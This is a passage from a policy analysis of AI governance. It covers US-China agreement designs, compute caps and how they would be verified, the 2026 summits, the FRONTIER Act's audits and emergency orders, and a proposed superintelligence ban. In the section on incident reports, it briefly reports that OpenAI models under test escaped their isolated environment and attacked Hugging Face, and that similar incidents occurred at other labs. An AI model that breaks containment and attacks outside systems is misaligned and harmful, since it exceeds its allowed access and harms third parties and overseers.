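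A domestic law can be conditional too. Congress could cap American training runs for as long as China capped its own. But American officials would need a way to check whether China was keeping to its cap, and the two caps might cover different things, for example if only one included the computing power used for reinforcement learning. Negotiators could agree on one definition and on what each side may do if the other breaks the rules. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) write in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that the supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking compliance probably requires several countries' help.

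How good the checks have to be depends on what a government thinks it could gain by cheating. In the earlier illustration of a prisoner's dilemma, each country gets 10 points if both hold back, 1 if both race, and 12 if it races while the other holds back. Suppose that the other side notices secret racing in time with probability *d*, and then races too. A cheater can expect

12 × (1 − *d*) + 1 × *d* = 12 − 11*d*

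points. That is less than the 10 points for keeping the agreement if *d* is above 2/11, or about 18 percent, so even rather poor inspections would be enough. But a government that valued being the only owner of superintelligence at 100 points would cheat unless the chance of detection was above 91 percent. In a trust dilemma, neither side wants to cheat, and the checks only have to reassure them.

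### A halt led by the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's plan of November 2025 is one of the strictest. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades. Companies could keep using the models they already have, but the coalition would restrict new training, chips and research:

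- **Training.** Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are free.
- **Chips.** Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, together outside a monitored facility.
- **Research.** Nobody may do research that would make general AI more capable or help people evade the checks. Work on narrow uses such as self-driving cars can continue.

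The cap is a hundredth of the threshold at which the American state laws only require a company to start reporting. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro used nearly ten times as much computing power as the plan would allow. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

The research ban is the most controversial part of the plan, but without it, a cap on training compute would only delay the models it prohibits, unless the coalition kept lowering the cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^24 in a little over four years, and a developer could then train it legally. If the requirement fell as fast as the comparison between GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro suggests,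 this would take about 20 months.

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement whose governing council would at first include only the United States and China. They expect the agreement to fail within a couple of years if other countries can keep building, so they want nearly every state to join. Members would get security and access to AI infrastructure. Countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips, and if one of them tried to build superintelligence, the coalition could impose sanctions and eventually use other means to disrupt the project. The restrictions might end once researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment problems and governments could prevent misuse.

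### A treaty that stops training after a warning

Scholefield and colleagues' conditional treaty would let companies keep building until there was evidence of danger. A developer that wanted to exceed a compute threshold would have to pass audits of its model, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable, applying the same standard to American and Chinese companies.

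This should be easier to agree to than a halt, because a government that doubts the danger can expect never to have to give anything up. Parts of the network already exist. By early 2025, Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had AI safety institutes or similar bodies. Several Chinese research organisations formed a joint counterpart that February, though it isn't a regulator.

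The treaty's weak point is the tests. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's AI safety institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. They also cite a researcher, Righetti, who points out that a model that fails a test of a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may not be dangerous in practice. For example, a model might answer hard biology questions but be unable to guide a beginner through making a weapon. A government that wanted its company to carry on could therefore always dispute a worrying result.

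Two treaties that require the same tests could therefore have very different effects, depending on who has the burden of proof. If regulators must show that a model is dangerous, training can continue after an ambiguous result. The researchers Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to show that a model is safe, so an ambiguous result would stop training.

Governments would also have to agree on a threshold. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Miotti and Wasil suggest that governments meet at least once a year to revise the threshold, while Heim and Koessler suggest revising it as often as every couple of months. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a limit revised annually would be three times too loose by the end of the year.

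### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues' *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) builds more directly on national rules. It proposes an International AI Organization that would work as follows:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for developing and using AI.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law and appoints a regulator to enforce them.
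3. The organization checks each country's rules and enforcement, and certifies those that meet the standards.
4. Certified countries refuse to import goods whose production involved AI from uncertified ones. They can also stop selling AI chips to them.

Aviation works similarly. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits national regulators, and the United States limits flights by airlines from countries whose oversight it finds inadequate. Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States between May 2021 and September 2023, after American officials downgraded Mexico's regulator.

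A small country could hardly ignore this kind of pressure, but China and the United States could. Each is such a large market that other governments might hesitate to shut out its goods, and customs officers can't tell by looking at car parts whether a foreign AI helped design them. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so it wouldn't apply to a military project to build superintelligence.

### What each design needs at home

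None of these agreements would enforce itself. Each requires domestic laws and agencies that mostly don't exist yet.

| Design | Who checks | What each country needs first | What comes closest now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt led by the US and China | Inspectors from the coalition, and each side's intelligence services | A ban on large training runs, a register of chips, access for inspectors to private data centres, limits on research | American export controls; neither country caps training |
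| Conditional treaty | A network of AI safety institutes | An institute with the legal power to examine unreleased models and stop training | CAISI and UK AISI, which test models but cannot stop a company |
| Jurisdictional certification | An international body that audits national regulators | A national regulator and import rules for goods made with AI | The EU's AI Act |

The state transparency laws could supply some of the paperwork for certification, but a foreign auditor would ask what the national government enforced. A federal law like the proposed FRONTIER Act would be a better start. China's Interim Measures exempt models that companies develop but don't offer to the public, so China would need rules for those models.

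A research ban would probably be the hardest to enact in the United States, where the Constitution protects scientific speech. Scher and colleagues note that the government already restricts the publication of nuclear research. But far more people work on AI than on nuclear weapons, and much of what they do is ordinary software engineering.

### How inspectors would check a limit on training

Training a large model takes many specialised chips, which are expensive and come from a few factories. Inspectors could therefore find existing chips, track new ones and monitor what they are used for. Smaller training runs are harder to catch. The figures below assume that each H100 chip runs at 40 percent of its full speed for six months.

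| Size of the training run | H100s needed | Approximate price of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 operations | 2 | $60,000 |
| 10^24 operations | 160 | $5 million |
| 10^26 operations | 16,000 | $500 million |

A cluster of 16,000 H100s needs a large building and roughly 20 megawatts of electricity, so intelligence services have a reasonable chance of finding it. But 160 H100s would fit in a few rooms, which is why Scher and colleagues set the limit for unmonitored clusters as low as 16. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach their cap of 10^24 operations, though they could pass 10^22 in 18 days.

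Chips that companies have already bought are a serious problem. The difference between Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the chips smuggled into China is enough for about 80 simultaneous runs of 10^26 operations each. If Beijing declared how many chips it had, American officials would have no good way to tell whether the count was complete. Scher and colleagues expect each side to assume that the other is hiding chips, and propose searching for them using sales records, power consumption data, whistleblowers and surprise inspections.

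| Task | What governments can do today | What they still need |
|---|---|---|
| Track new chips | Follow most advanced chips from the factories in Taiwan | Similar records from Chinese factories |
| Find large data centres | Use satellite images, electricity use and intelligence | Confidence that none is hidden |
| Find small clusters | Very little | A complete register and the right to search |
| See what chips are doing | Send inspectors into a site, if its owner lets them in | Tamper-resistant devices that report how a chip is used |
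| Detect banned research | Interview researchers and protect whistleblowers | An agreed line between banned and permitted work |

Even an inspector inside the building has to distinguish training from ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks and then trains it on the results. While the model attempts the tasks, the chips do much the same work as when it serves customers. Chips that could report their own activity would help, but the technology is at an early stage, and an owner could refuse to install the necessary updates. Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors to have continuous physical access at first, which could expose trade secrets.

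Inspectors may find people easier to track. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to ban. If hundreds of them suddenly left their jobs or stopped publishing, foreign intelligence services might notice. But researchers could also work on banned ideas while claiming to work on permitted ones.

The checks also have to work fast, because the plan leaves existing chips in place so that people can keep using today's AI. A government that quit the agreement could immediately use those chips for training. With 100,000 H100s in one place, it could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about a month. Scher and colleagues estimate that destroying the chips and dismantling their supply chain would extend that time to a decade or more. They decided against it because the cost would be much greater.

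### Would China cheat?

Many Americans doubt that China would keep an agreement, and the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme shows that such doubts can be justified. But an agreement that one side partly breaks can still be safer than no agreement.

In the earlier invented example with four home developers and two foreign ones, the total risk of a catastrophe was 34 percent. An agreement that cut every developer's risk by nine tenths would lower the total to about 4 percent. If one of the foreign developers cheated, and secrecy raised its risk from the original 10 percent to 15, the total would be about 18 percent. This is still slightly below the 19 percent that would remain if the home country made its own developers perfectly safe while both foreign ones kept racing.

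This answers only half of the objection, because the calculation counts catastrophes but leaves out who would be in control if the secret project succeeded. Someone who fears Chinese dominance as much as an AI disaster could reasonably want much stronger proof before signing.

China would also have reason to distrust the United States, which has far more AI chips to hide and could build a dangerous system faster if it left the agreement. Chinese negotiators would have at least as much reason as American ones to demand inspections, which might make them more willing to accept some in return.

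### Would the United States lose its lead?

Scher and colleagues concede that their plan gives up America's technological lead. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that American laboratories must stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

The concession may be larger than necessary. If nobody could train above 10^24 operations, American companies would keep their better existing models and still have more chips to run them on. China could narrow the gap by copying or stealing those models, but it couldn't legally train a stronger one. The United States would mainly lose the chance to extend its lead. Bessent's defenders would also face fewer new threats, though the cap wouldn't affect models attackers already have.

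That might make the plan harder for China to accept, since it would be agreeing to stay behind. A Chinese leader would agree only if he feared American superintelligence, or an AI that nobody controlled, more than he wanted to catch up. The conditional treaty would be easier on China because it lets a country that is behind keep catching up until some model, probably an American one, fails an audit.

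Scher and colleagues argue that both countries would agree to a halt if their leaders understood the danger. They may be right, but leaders who accept the same facts can still disagree about the odds of catastrophe and about whether losing to a rival would be worse.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The United States and China discussed AI at three summits in 2026. After President Trump visited Beijing in May, a Chinese spokesman announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

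Trade officials took charge of these talks. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* cites China's Commerce Ministry as saying that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng would set up the dialogue within the existing economic consultations. Their teams met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September and held the first session. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that the teams discussed sharing information about AI risks and warning each other of threats.

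President Xi Jinping visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical accounts of the outcome. Both announce a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. The White House promised the next session "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November 2026". The White House account also calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese account uses "AI".

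Neither passage limits training or capability, or defines an incident. VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* adds that the governments had not said which agencies would use the channel. Its source is the Russian state broadcaster RT, but the claim fits what the two governments published.

The leaders' own statements differed more. Trump said before the September summit that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). At the White House, Xi called on both countries to "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control".

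They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. That day Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) reports that he also called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that need careful management.

China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that China and the United States should coordinate more closely against the safety risks of AI and keep the technology under human control. It presents this as Xi's position and doesn't record an agreement on AI.

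American officials described a more productive meeting. Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. The agreement also wouldn't limit what companies can build.

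Some reports went further, including BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which gives no clear source for its headline. The phrase "minimum guardrails" isn't in China's account, though Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". Frudd's Epoch Times article *Bessent* (2026) also quotes him as saying that both leaders want "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He added that regulation must not destroy trillions of dollars of value.

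Trump's remarks are hard to reconcile unless he distinguishes global rules, which he rejects, from a few modest rules that Washington and Beijing might each adopt. A conditional treaty with a high threshold might count as modest, but a halt could not. He also said that "whoever wins SI wins", which is close to the belief that makes cheating attractive. Xi's phrase is also unclear, since human control could mean a cap on capability, a person who approves each military strike, or the Communist Party's control over Chinese companies.

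The next session of the dialogue was due by the end of November, but reports up to 28 November don't make clear whether it took place. The leaders' next chance to meet was the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### Did any domestic rule influence the talks?

Supporters of national rules would have a strong argument if those rules had led the two governments to negotiate, but the published accounts don't connect the talks with SB 53, the RAISE Act, the EU's AI Act or China's Interim Measures. The accounts are short, so negotiators may have discussed these laws in private. The incident channel resembles the reporting duties in the state laws, but officials could have taken the idea from the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. The evidence would be much better if the two governments defined an AI incident in words borrowed from one of the laws.

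National rules could at least help make the channel useful, because a government can't pass on a warning it never received. Companies now send their reports to California, which has no duty to forward them to Beijing, and the state's narrow definition of an incident excludes some events a foreign government would want to know about. The FRONTIER Act's broader definition would help.

Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected when the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says that stopping further export controls is very important for China. This suggests that Washington has something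 to offer in return for limits on AI, though neither government has said that it made or received such an offer.

### The time left for an agreement

Two rough schedules show how much would have to happen. The fast one assumes that a frightening incident changes both leaders' minds in January 2027. Their governments sign a text within about eight weeks, as happened after Kennedy's promise in 1963. They pass laws as quickly as SB 53 passed, and start inspections without waiting for those laws. The slow one begins with the next American president and follows the pace of the Biological Weapons Convention.

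| Step | Position in late November 2026 | Fast schedule | Slow schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both leaders want a limit | Trump rejects global rules; Xi has named no specific limit | January 2027 | January 2029 |
| They sign a text | Researchers have drafts, but the governments have published none | March 2027 | Mid-2031 |
| The limit takes effect in domestic law | Neither country caps training | March 2028 | Spring 2034 |
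| Inspectors have found and can monitor the chips | Not started | March 2028, if everything goes well | 2034 or later |

In January 2026, Amodei thought powerful AI was perhaps one or two years away. Even the fast schedule ends two months after the later of those dates. Scher and colleagues cite median forecasts between 2028 and 2033 for AI that can automate AI research, so a fast agreement would arrive before most of those dates and a slow one after all of them. If the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert forecast of 2050 is right, there is time for the slow schedule and several failed attempts.

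The fast schedule is also unusually optimistic. Kennedy could build on years of earlier talks, but the AI dialogue has barely begun. Its officials are also arguing about tariffs and chips. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding limits as political support grows. That is closer to how governments have usually reached arms control agreements, but it takes time.

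Leaders who suddenly became frightened could start with a cruder step, ordering a halt at the largest known data centres and letting each other's inspectors watch those sites, without waiting for a chip register or new research laws. The American president might lack the legal authority, but the June order against Anthropic shows how quickly an administration can act before a court has ruled. Such a halt would cover projects that need about 16,000 H100s but miss those that need a few hundred. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a developer could do the same work with fewer than 2,000 chips after two years, so governments would have roughly two years to build the rest of the system.

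## Which national measures help even if rivals do not join?

An agreement between Washington and Beijing may come too late or never, so it matters which national measures help without one. If rivals do not join, they may overtake the companies that a measure slows down, and the danger it removes at home may return in a foreign model. Reporting an accident takes a company little time, so rivals gain almost nothing from being exempt. The value of a months-long pause depends heavily on what rivals do in the meantime.

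### Incident reports and secure weights

Incident reports help companies avoid one another's mistakes. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Institute for Progress notes that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have since reported similar incidents, and MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports another at Meta. A regulator that learns of such a breakout within days can warn other developers to check their own test environments.

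The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would require accident reports to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Under the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, state attorneys general could ask for the reports, but the department's yearly report to Congress would contain only anonymised, aggregated information. Accidents in Chinese laboratories would remain unreported. A published American report might help a Chinese company avoid the same accident, but a confidential one couldn't.

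Protecting model weights from theft matters more when rivals keep racing, because theft can erase a lead in a day. It also keeps dangerous models away from criminals. The Institute for Progress recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and defence and intelligence agencies agree on security guidelines and test them in a government facility. Strict security would probably slow researchers a little, and it would not affect models that foreign developers build themselves.

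### Testing models and blocking releases

In January 2026, Dario Amodei still wanted to start with transparency rules, but by June he had decided it was time for binding requirements. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have created paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws like SB 53, which were meant to provide evidence for better-targeted rules. Amodei now writes that such measures "are not enough" and worries that even the latest government action is at least a year behind the technology.

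His main evidence is the hacking ability of Mythos Preview, which his own company built and tested. He doesn't cite any report filed under a transparency law. That supports his conclusion, since the danger became clear before California published its first summary of incidents, but it also suggests that the transparency laws did little of what he had expected them to do.

Amodei would model AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release. Amodei would limit this power to the four risks and add safeguards against political favouritism. He also wants strong security for model weights and prompt incident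 reports, and accepts that stricter measures may become necessary if AI begins to threaten humanity as a whole.

If a government blocks a release, the company loses sales but can keep developing the model, so the country largely keeps its technical lead. This continued development is also the main weakness of a power to block releases, because automated research happens mostly inside the company and would not be stopped.

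The benefit of blocking a release also fades as foreign developers catch up. UK AISI estimated that open-weight models trail the leading models in hacking by four to seven months, so a freely available foreign model might match a blocked American one within that time. Defenders could use those months to repair software. If rivals had already caught up, attackers could use the foreign model, and the block would mainly protect people from accidents with the American one.

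### The FRONTIER Act's two kinds of audit

The FRONTIER Act would put outside checks into federal law. Crowell & Moring dates its introduction to June 2026, but U.S. House records show that it went to committee on 23 July. The June date probably refers to the Great American AI Act. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that the same sponsors released that draft on 4 June and later split it up.

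Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit, as in Illinois. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that only "very large" developers would need a licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions are adequate. These are companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The verifier would also examine models the company uses only internally and report at least every six months.

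The standard for "adequate" is looser than it may sound, because a company must reduce risk only until a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would probably save 100,000 lives through medical research but had a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that killed a million people. The expected loss would be 10,000 lives, so the model could pass. People in other countries might share the danger without having any say in the decision.

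If the verifier finds a problem, the company has 14 days to say how it will respond. The bill would fine a company that didn't answer, but not one that answered and rejected the verifier's advice, although later regulations might require corrections. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that helped develop the idea of licensed verifiers, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

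The checks would also start slowly. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, large developers would have until July 2028 to hire their first compliance auditor. The government would have until late December 2027 to write the rules for licensing verifiers. If it licensed the first verifier three months later, the largest companies would have until March 2029 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until that autumn. Companies could start earlier, but the legal deadlines are too late if transformative AI arrives by 2028.

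Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the bill and may proceed without her Republican co-author. Lau and colleagues say the new version would let states keep stricter laws and would add audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power could be available much sooner, because the bill sets no waiting period for it. The power covers training and internal use as well as release, so it reaches the systems that Amodei's blocking power would miss. An order would work as follows:

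1. A licensed verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a verifier.
2. The Secretary gives the developer a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time.
3. A provisional order stops or restricts work on the model for up to 45 days. The developer can ask for a hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order.
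4. A final order, based on written findings, lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it, but only with new findings each time.

Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who broke an order wilfully could go to prison for ten years.

The Secretary might not have to wait until disaster was close. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material *risk* of mass casualties or enormous damage. Read literally, these definitions require only that the risk be present. A company would dispute that reading in court.

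An order against one company sets the country back less than it sets back the company. A provisional and a final order would together last 135 days, longer than the country's lead, which Epoch AI estimates at four months. But other American companies could keep working, and one of them would probably become the leading developer within weeks. If the danger came from a method that all of them used, the Secretary would have to issue several orders, and the country's lead would shrink. The Secretary might then hesitate for fear of China.

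The order would also cover new models the developer trained largely on the restricted model's outputs, but it would not bind a Chinese company that had distilled the restricted model without the developer's help.

The emergency power would also restrict the government. Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that it would be the only way for any federal official to limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A president could not use one general decree to halt training at all the largest data centres for that reason. A later law implementing an agreement with China would have to refer expressly to the emergency-power section to authorise halts on the same ground.

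An order also achieves little if the company can't carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act, another July bill, would require developers of advanced AI to maintain a way to shut their systems down (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026).

### A pause and a permanent ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go much further. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), employees of several leading AI companies endorsed their bill when they unveiled it on 23 September. In a one-page summary, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describe three main steps:

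- **A pause.** Advanced AI development stops until a new federal agency is running and has rules and a process for reviewing models.
- **A permanent ban.** Nobody may develop or deploy superintelligence. People who break the ban or the pause face up to 20 years in prison, and companies face the "corporate death penalty", which means forced dissolution.
- **Diplomacy.** The United States seeks international agreements and uses tools such as export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

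The definition of superintelligence determines when the ban would take effect. The summary covers AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could disempower humanity. Crowell & Moring lists narrower criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research and to enter secured systems without permission. The July attack on Hugging Face suggests that some existing models can already enter secured systems this way. If one such ability were enough, the ban would affect current systems, but if a model needed all of them, the ban might not apply until much later.

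A pause protects people from new domestic AI systems, including ones that companies keep secret. Its length would depend on how quickly the government set up the agency. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, opened a year after Congress created it in July 2010. A year-long pause would erase the American lead unless Chinese developers also slowed down considerably.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, opposes the bill. Its president, Daniel Castro, argues in a statement that a ban would sacrifice medical and economic benefits because of largely speculative risks. He also says China will not stop just because the United States does, so the ban would give Beijing an advantage "while doing nothing to eliminate the underlying risks".

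Castro is probably right that China would continue, though perhaps more slowly. But a measure can reduce a risk without eliminating it. In the earlier invented example, making the home developers perfectly safe lowered the total risk from 34 to 19 percent. The risk from each of the two foreign developers would have to rise from 10 to almost 19 percent before the home country's restraint increased the total risk. That could happen if the foreign developers took the lead and built more powerful systems than they otherwise would have. The calculation leaves out the economic and military losses that worry Castro.

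His objection is stronger against the permanent ban than against a short pause. Any lead eventually runs out if one side stops and the other keeps going, so a permanent ban needs other countries to join at some point. The bill addresses this by instructing the government to seek agreements. But according to the summary, neither the pause nor the ban depends on what other countries do, so American negotiators would have given up their main concession in advance. Congress could avoid this by making the pause conditional, like Kennedy's promise on nuclear tests.

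### The measures under different forecasts

The table compares the measures if transformative AI arrives by 2028 and if it arrives after 2035, assuming China adopts nothing similar. "Lead" means the United States is a few months ahead, and "no lead" means China is level. E marks an entry with at least some direct evidence, and J marks a judgement.

| Measure | By 2028, lead | By 2028, no lead | After 2035, lead | After 2035, no lead |
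|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Some help: officials get warnings, but the first public summaries start only in 2027 (E) | Some help: it costs almost no speed (J) | Very useful: years of reports can improve later rules (J) | Very useful: the lessons don't depend on who leads (J) |
| Security of weights | Very useful: thieves have already breached a major AI company, and a theft could end the lead (E) | Useful: it keeps models from criminals (J) | Useful: it protects each new advance for a while (J) | Useful: criminals remain a danger (J) |
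| Third-party testing | Useful only if existing testers start now: the FRONTIER Act's deadlines run past 2028 (E) | Useful if quick: long tests would create pressure to skip them (J) | Very useful: testers have time to improve their methods (J) | Useful: better methods may also make tests faster (J) |
| Power to block a release | Useful: it gives defenders roughly the four to seven months that UK AISI measured for hacking (E) | Weak against misuse: attackers can use foreign models (J) | Useful: it gives defenders time after each advance (J) | Weak against misuse, but it still stops unsafe products (J) |
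| Emergency power to halt development | Very useful: the June order against Anthropic shows how fast officials can act (E) | Useful, but officials may hesitate (J) | Useful for dangers that tests miss (J) | Useful as a last resort, with the same hesitation (J) |
| Pause | Useful if it is shorter than the lead and researchers use it for safety work (J) | Risky: China leads at once unless it slows down too (J) | Too early now, useful once danger is near (J) | Better in an agreement, which there is time to negotiate (J) |
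| Permanent ban | Buys months, then fails unless China joins (J) | Protects only against home developers, while China moves ahead (J) | Weak alone: a lead of months can't last for years (J) | Weak alone, but it could be one half of an agreement (J) |

Most entries are judgements because no government has tried these measures on frontier AI for long. The actual outcome may also fall between the two forecasts. IFP cites a simple model by METR, a research organisation, in which AI can do more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032.

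A government that doesn't know which column describes its situation can adopt incident reporting, security and testing measures at little risk. It can also create an emergency power without using it. A pause is a harder choice. It could be the most valuable measure if timelines are short and the country really is ahead, but it could put a less careful rival in front if the country is not as far ahead as it thinks.

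### Measures that also prepare an agreement

Some measures would help at home now and make a later international agreement possible. IFP built its August 2026 package around this idea, in response to a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means to "pace" automated AI research. IFP found some evidence that companies are getting closer to automating their research, but less evidence about how much this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be.

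IFP looked for measures that would be worthwhile even if the danger turned out to be small. One criterion was that a measure should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries. If the danger became serious, IFP would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research. Companies that crossed them would get incentives to move computing power and staff into safety research or useful applications. Under these measures, AI could still improve faster than it does today.

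None of the 23 recommendations would immediately stop a company from training a model. They include more transparency about automated research, and defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, which would help no matter which country's AI caused the harm. They also include tighter chip controls, action against distillation, and more electricity and data centres, all to extend the American lead. These measures are consistent with the more cautious ones only if the government uses the extra lead to slow down when necessary.

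Compute reporting would help enforce both national rules and an international agreement. If companies told the government where their large clusters were and which big training runs they had started, officials could check who was above a legal threshold. Under an agreement, the same records would give foreign inspectors a starting point. President Biden's 2023 order required reports of this kind, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Institute for Progress recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security track sales of American chips, which would provide part of the record. The government would have to guard the list, because spies and saboteurs could use it to find the clusters.

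Training inspectors takes longer than drafting a missing form. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, about a sixth of what it would cost to buy the chips for a six-month training run of 10^26 operations. CAISI's staff could test American models now and help inspect Chinese sites later. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would also gain useful experience, but mostly in judging companies' precautions. They would need different training to find hidden chips or recognise a secret training run.

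IFP also proposes that CAISI and industry jointly develop verification technology and coordinate the building of a fully verifiable data centre. American officials could use the data centre to test, without China's permission, whether they can detect a forbidden training run without exposing trade secrets. They could then show Chinese officials the results in the bilateral AI dialogue, which IFP wants the two governments to use to prepare verification measures.
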